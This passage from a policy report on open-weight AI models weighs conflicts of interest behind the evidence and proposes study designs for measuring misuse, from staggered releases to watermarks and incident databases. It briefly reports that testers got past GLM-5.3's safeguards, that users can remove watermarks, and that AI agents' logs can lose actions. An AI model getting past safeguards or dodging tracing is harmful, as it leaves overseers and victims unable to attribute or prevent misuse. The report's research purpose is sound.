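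These positions overlap more than the public debate suggests. The red zone is itself a restriction, and Seger and colleagues did not oppose publishing ordinary models. The practical disagreement is about which models to restrict and who has to prove that a model is safe enough to publish.

### The interests behind the evidence

Many of the organisations that supply data on open models also earn money from them or compete with them.

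| Organisation | Evidence it supplied or funded | Interest | Signed the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Download records | Hosts open models | Yes |
| Vercel | Traffic by developer | Sells access to open and closed models | Yes |
| CrowdStrike | Reports on hackers' use of models | Sells security services | Yes |
| Linux Foundation | Funding for the $8.8 trillion estimate | Supports open-source projects | Yes |
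| OpenAI | Worst-case tests of gpt-oss | Sells closed models and publishes some open ones | Yes |
| Anthropic | Tests of GLM-5.3, reports on misuse | Sells closed models | No |
| Z.ai | Its own test scores, the three-zone framework | Publishes open models and sells access to them | No |

Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Both benefit when more organisations run models, whoever trained them. The letter also defends distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Several signatories build models and could benefit from lenient rules on distillation.

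Habibi's theory implies that closed developers should want limits on open release, at least when they are far ahead. Google and OpenAI nevertheless signed the letter, though both publish some smaller models and signing didn't commit them to anything. Anthropic didn't sign, but that doesn't prove it favours restrictions.

Z.ai's part in the framework raises a subtler problem. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for the most intensive testing when an open model surpasses the best closed ones, and lighter measures when it is well behind them. This fits the logic of marginal risk, but it also suits Z.ai, whose models usually trail. The framework also presents Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, although Anthropic's staff got past that model's safeguards in most of their tests.

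A result can be true even when the organization reporting it has an interest in the outcome. CrowdStrike's finding that hackers mostly used Claude doesn't support restricting open models, and it came from exposed servers that other investigators could in principle have examined. Results deserve more trust when they go against the interest of whoever reports them, or when a rival or a public institute can repeat the test.

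Agreement among expert reviews is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people often write both the reviews and the research. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, whose papers supply much of the reasoning about marginal risk and safeguards, were all in the writing group for the 2026 safety report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face commented on its drafts, though the writers kept full control of the text. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but three reviews that rely on the same few papers shouldn't count as three separate findings.

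## Study designs that could fill the gaps

A trial that randomly assigned people to an open or a monitored model could only show what volunteers do. Other designs could measure effects on crime, prices and security. Companies and researchers have tried parts of some of these designs, but developers, platforms and the police hold most of the data.

| Open question | Design | Data needed | Who holds them | Main weakness |
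|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does wider access change? | Staggered release | Users' activity and results | Developer | Criminals don't apply |
| What do public weights add to a hosted service? | Service first, weights later | Daily prices, traffic, misuse reports | Marketplaces, security companies | Short gaps |
| Does freer hosting lower prices? | Licence change | Hosts' prices and revenue | Hosts | Few hosts |
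| Do platform bans reduce harm? | Comparison with other platforms | Uploads, victims' reports | Platforms, helplines | Banned files move |
| How much harm do providers miss? | Victim and police surveys | Interviews, seized devices | Statistics agencies, police | Victims can't name the model |
| How many cases did nobody record? | Overlapping lists | Individual case records | Police, banks, charities | Lists aren't independent |
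| Which model wrote a text? | Marks in the output | Texts and a detector | Developers, investigators | Users can remove marks |
| What share of incidents involve open models? | Standard report fields | Model names and versions | Incident databases | Many unknowns |
| Does openness make a catastrophe likelier? | Precursor measures | Trials, near misses | Laboratories, suppliers, police | Uncertain link to the catastrophe |

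### Opening a model in stages

In a staggered release, a developer gives some people access to a model before others. If a lottery decides who gets access first, comparing the two groups over the same weeks shows the effect of access.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a proposal from a publisher of open-weight models, describes suitable stages. First a few people use a hosted service, then everyone can use a monitored one, then customers can fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and then the weights may be released. The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step. Z.ai went through similar stages with GLM-5.3, starting with security partners it had vetted. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying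 such a delay on safety grounds.

Neither example is a controlled study, because hand-picked partners differ from everyone else. A developer could instead use a lottery to choose which security teams get a model six weeks early. If 600 teams applied and 300 were chosen, the developer could compare how many flaws each half fixed in that time. This design would provide little evidence about criminals, who are unlikely to apply under their real names.

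A developer can open a hosted service one country at a time, but weights published in one country are available everywhere. Casper and colleagues discuss an intermediate option in which users run part of the model and the developer keeps the remaining layers on its servers. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part of a small model, but how hard this is with a large model is not well understood.

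Studies of open model releases could use a check from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of programmers at one company. The study compared AI users with non-users in the same month after three releases of Claude models, then repeated the test for a month with no release. If an effect also appears in the month with no release, something other than a release is separating the groups. The method can't detect an effect that reaches both groups equally. This is a problem for studying misuse, because someone with early access can build an exploit and sell it to people without access.

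### First a service, then the weights

For eleven days before it published Kimi K3's weights, Moonshot AI offered the model only as a service. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's abilities during that time. A study of openness would instead track prices, traffic and reported misuse each day, before and after the weights came out. New models tend to gain users in their first weeks anyway, so the study should compare Kimi K3 with closed models of the same age.

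Eleven days is too short for most break-ins to be discovered, and other news can change how hard investigators look for them. In the week that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Over 20 or 30 launches, such coincidences should roughly average out. Developers could help by choosing the waiting time at random, say between two and eight weeks, so that the release date is unrelated to the news.

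### Changes of licence

A new licence changes what companies may do with a model without changing who can download it. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 placed few requirements on large companies. According to Willison, products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. K3's licence is stricter for hosting companies above a revenue threshold.

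Researchers could compare hosts just below that threshold with hosts just above it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. But only seven companies offered K3 on OpenRouter on the first day, and many hosts don't publish their revenue. Comparing K2 with K3 wouldn't help much either, because K3 is also a better model. The cleanest case would be a developer changing the licence on weights it has already published. Even then, researchers would learn only about prices and competition, because criminals ignore licences.

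### When a platform changes its rules

Civitai's ban on models of real people is the most promising existing case to study, because researchers already have data from before the ban. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025 in which Civitai users offered payment for models or images. Of these, 323 asked for a real person's likeness. The paper's data and code are public. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804 of 221,304 files on the site imitated real people.

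A follow-up study would have to separate the effects of several changes. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, dates one tightening of Civitai's rules to 23 April 2025. The number of new harmful models on the site barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, while other models quickly moved to a less moderated site. Civitai then banned content depicting real people in May, and 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws as well as payment processors. Comparing Civitai with another platform under the same laws would help separate the laws' effect from the ban's.

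Hugging Face is a poor comparison platform for measuring the effect of a ban because users moved banned models there. Suppose a ban removes 1,000 models from one platform and users re-upload 300 of them to another. The total across both platforms falls by 700, but subtracting the second platform's change from the first's gives −1,000 − 300 = −1,300, which makes the ban look almost twice as effective as it was.

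Researchers can trace some of these moves with hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. 404 Media used a list of deleted Civitai models and their hashes to find copies on Hugging Face, where uploaders had given them names like "Test model". *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some of the copies stayed online for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Matching hashes misses any copy whose file has been changed, even slightly.

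*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) comes closest to the full design. It tracked three websites after MrDeepfakes, a large deepfake pornography site, shut down in 2025. In one year, each had more posts and contributors than MrDeepfakes had in seven years. The study also compared deepfake forums with other forums on the same site to account for the site's overall growth. The deepfake forums grew faster in five of seven cases. This is good evidence that users moved, but post counts don't measure the number of victims, so a study of Civitai's ban would also need reports from helplines.

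### Asking victims and examining devices

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that developers infer how people misuse downloaded models from abuse of similar closed services. This method would miss offenders who avoid those services to escape monitoring.

Surveys can capture misuse that AI providers don't notice. National crime surveys already ask people about fraud they never reported, and could add questions about cloned voices and fake sexual images. The samples would have to be large. If 1% of people experience such a harm each year, a survey needs about 28,000 respondents in each of two years for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.25%. Even a survey that large could measure only the total harm, not the share that involved open models, because victims rarely know which model the offender used.

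Police can sometimes find out whether an offender used an open or a closed model. Examiners could take a random sample of seized devices and record which model files they found and whether the owner used a hosted service. They could identify unmodified files by their hashes, without running them. The sample would include only offenders the police had caught, and finding a model on a computer doesn't prove that the owner used it for the crime. No country appears to have published a survey like this that separates open models from closed ones.

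### Estimating cases that nobody recorded

Suppose the police and a charity keep independent lists of AI-assisted frauds. The share of the charity's cases that the police also recorded then estimates the share of all cases that the police recorded. This gives an estimated total of

*N* = *A* × *B* / *M*

where *A* and *B* are the lengths of the two lists and *M* is the number of cases on both. With invented figures:

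| Model used | Police list | Charity's list | On both | Different cases recorded | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 40 | 30 | 4 | 66 | 300 |
| Closed | 160 | 120 | 64 | 216 | 300 |

The lists contain over three times as many closed-model cases, but the estimated totals are equal, so the method has corrected for detection bias. The open-model estimate is fragile because it depends on four matches. A fifth would lower it to 240. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small numbers, gives about 253:

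(*A* + 1)(*B* + 1) / (*M* + 1) − 1

It matters even more that the two lists are independent. If the charity passes some of its cases to the police and ten open-model cases end up on both lists, the estimate falls to 120. Matching errors also affect the estimate, which rises to 600 if someone misses two of the four matches.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents whose logs had lost some actions. The true number was known, so the estimates could be checked. With two activity logs and a record of the final result, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to just under 90%. With the activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. In one of the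 simulated tests, matching records by content instead of by an exact identifier reduced the success rate to about 40%. Nothing in the estimates revealed these failures.

The existing AI incident databases are poorly suited to this method. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that they rely on media coverage, so the same news story can put an incident in two databases. Matching entries across databases is also difficult. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says that the OECD's monitor may split one incident into several entries when new articles appear after its four-day window, while the AI Incident Database sometimes groups related events under one title.

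Records from banks, police and helplines would be more independent, though privacy law may restrict matching them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many incidents went unrecorded and how many people died in them. A study of fraud could estimate unrecorded losses in the same way. But no version of the method can count cases that could never appear on any list, such as images an offender makes and never shares.

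### Marks that identify a model

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that a detector can recognise. The provider of a closed service can add one during generation. Someone running an open model can switch that step off, so the developer has to build the pattern into the weights.

Even an imperfect detector could be useful for research. Suppose it recognises 90% of a model's texts and wrongly flags 1% of others. Among 10,000 scam messages, of which the model wrote 100, it would flag 90 correctly and 99 wrongly. That is useless for accusing anyone, but a researcher who knows both error rates can still recover the model's share:

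(0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.01

The calculation works only if the 90% also holds for copies that criminals have modified. Newer watermarks survive some modifications. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that marks remained easy to detect after the model was compressed, which many users do to save memory. It also notes that training a model to follow instructions can weaken the mark in its answers while leaving it strong in general text. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a mark that survives better than an earlier method's when the model is merged with another.

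Attackers can combine several modifications to a watermarked model, or train a new model on its answers. Casper and colleagues say they have not seen a text watermark designed to withstand several such changes in sequence. They also describe tests that compare two models' weights to tell whether one was derived from the other. These tests could identify a model file on a seized computer, but not the model that wrote a scam message. Checking all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons.

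Casper and colleagues reviewed technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025, and none of the reports mentioned methods for tracing the model. Even if every developer started marking its models now, criminals could keep using the ones already released.

### What an incident report should record

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, structure their data fields differently, and it argues for standard reporting. *Whose Risks Count?* linked 1,901 incidents to the companies that provided or deployed the system, but not to the maker of an underlying model. That way, an incident involving a face-swapping app that runs an open model would be linked only to the app's owner.

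A few extra fields would make openness visible:

| Field | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Name, file hash, unknown |
| Were the weights public that day? | Yes, no, unknown |
| Where the model ran | Private computer, developer's service, another host, unknown |
| Modification | None, refusals removed, other, unknown |
| Basis for naming the model | Logs, seized device, offender's statement, guess |
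| Number of victims | Number or range |
| Case number | The same in every database |

The date matters because a closed model can become open, as Kimi K3 did. A common case number would make it much easier to match incidents that appear on more than one list. The number of victims would distinguish a single fraud from an entire malware campaign, which *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records only once.

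Databases would have to accept "unknown" as an answer to which model was involved, or people may name the most famous one. If most reports are then marked "unknown", the data will at least show how rarely people can identify the model.

### How large an effect has to be

A study can miss a real effect because the data vary too much from month to month. Suppose a helpline receives 400 reports a month, with a standard deviation of 80, and researchers compare the 12 months before a release with the 12 months after. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the change has to be at least

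2.8 × 80 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 91 reports a month

or about 23% of 400. A release that raised misuse by 10% would usually go undetected. The calculation also assumes that the months are independent. If busy months tend to follow busy months, with a correlation of 0.5, the 12 months are worth only about four independent ones, and the smallest detectable rise is about 40%.

A comparison group helps if its reports rise and fall with those of the affected group. Suppose a second helpline, for a harm that the release can't affect, has the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.8 with the first. The difference between them has a standard deviation of

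80 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 51

and the smallest detectable rise falls to about 14%. With a correlation below 0.5, subtracting the second series adds more noise than it removes.

Splitting the same reports into weeks barely helps if the noise is random, because each weekly count is proportionally noisier. More detailed data help when they explain some of the variation. If an average of 400 independent events happened each month, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 20. Most of the standard deviation of 80 must therefore come from something else, such as advertising campaigns or large scams with many victims. If researchers could use records of these to halve the standard deviation, they could detect a rise of 11%.

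Details about each report can help even more. Suppose 40 of the 400 monthly reports involve the kind of model being studied, with a standard deviation of 10. A release that raises this number by half adds 20 reports, which is only 5% of the total and too small a change to detect among all reports. If researchers counted only the reports involving that kind of model, they could detect a rise of 11 or 12.

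### Harms too rare to count

These methods don't work for catastrophes. Suppose open release doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 2%. The chance of a decade without one would fall from 90% to 82%, so ten years without an attack would hardly distinguish the two cases. A single attack wouldn't show which was true either, and waiting for enough attacks to calculate a rate would mean suffering the harm the research is meant to help prevent.

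Researchers can instead measure precursors, the steps that would have to come before a catastrophe. NTIA recommended that the US government keep a list of specific risks, each with indicators, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses. The indicators could be technical, such as what AI agents can do, or social, such as how easy it is to get certain materials.

The most informative precursors concern the hardest step of an attack. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an attacker's chances of completing them are 50%, 10% and 50%. The chance of completing all three is 2.5%. A model that raises the middle chance to 20% doubles the overall chance, but one that raises the first to 60% increases it by only a fifth. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls abilities that decide the outcome in this way "bottleneck capabilities".

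For biology, researchers could repeat the harmless laboratory trials with each generation of open models and track success on the hardest task. Companies that make synthetic DNA could report how many suspicious orders they stop, and police could record which models they find when they foil a plot. eWeek reports that Z.ai has published a ledger of 2,436 flaws its models found in 269 open-source projects. To study hacking, researchers could check how many of those flaws had been fixed by the day GLM-5.3's weights came out, which would indicate whether the two-week delay gave defenders enough time.

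Precursors can mislead too. Companies may block more DNA orders because their screening has improved, not because more people are attempting misuse, and progress on one step of an attack doesn't matter if another step remains impossible. Nobody can fully check the link between a precursor and a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but agreeing on thresholds in advance would at least make it harder to explain away a bad result.

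### Registering a study before a release

Researchers register a study by depositing a dated plan before they have any results. The plan for a release study would name the main outcome, the dates, the comparison group and the reasons for excluding data. Without a plan, a researcher could try ten outcomes and report only the one that changed. Zhang compares specifying the attacker before a safety test to writing a plan before a medical trial.

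Theodoro registered all five studies in the paper with a 90% success rate as the threshold for passing, so readers can see that excluding 23 runs made the difference between passing and narrowly failing. A study can still pass a registered test by luck. An earlier study passed with 94%, but 30 new simulations with different random losses averaged 89%.

Writing the plan takes a developer little effort, but making it public reveals the release date to competitors, and a promise to publish the results may produce evidence for a lawsuit. Delaying the release is also risky when a rival can overtake a model within weeks, as GLM-5.3 did with Kimi K3 on hacking tests. But outside researchers can collect fraud reports and prices before the release without delaying it.

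The developer could also keep its plan secret until the release by publishing only a hash of it beforehand. If it then published the plan, anyone could check that the text had not changed. It could still cheat by preparing several plans and revealing only the one that gave the result it wanted, so an independent registry would have to record how many hashes the developer had deposited.
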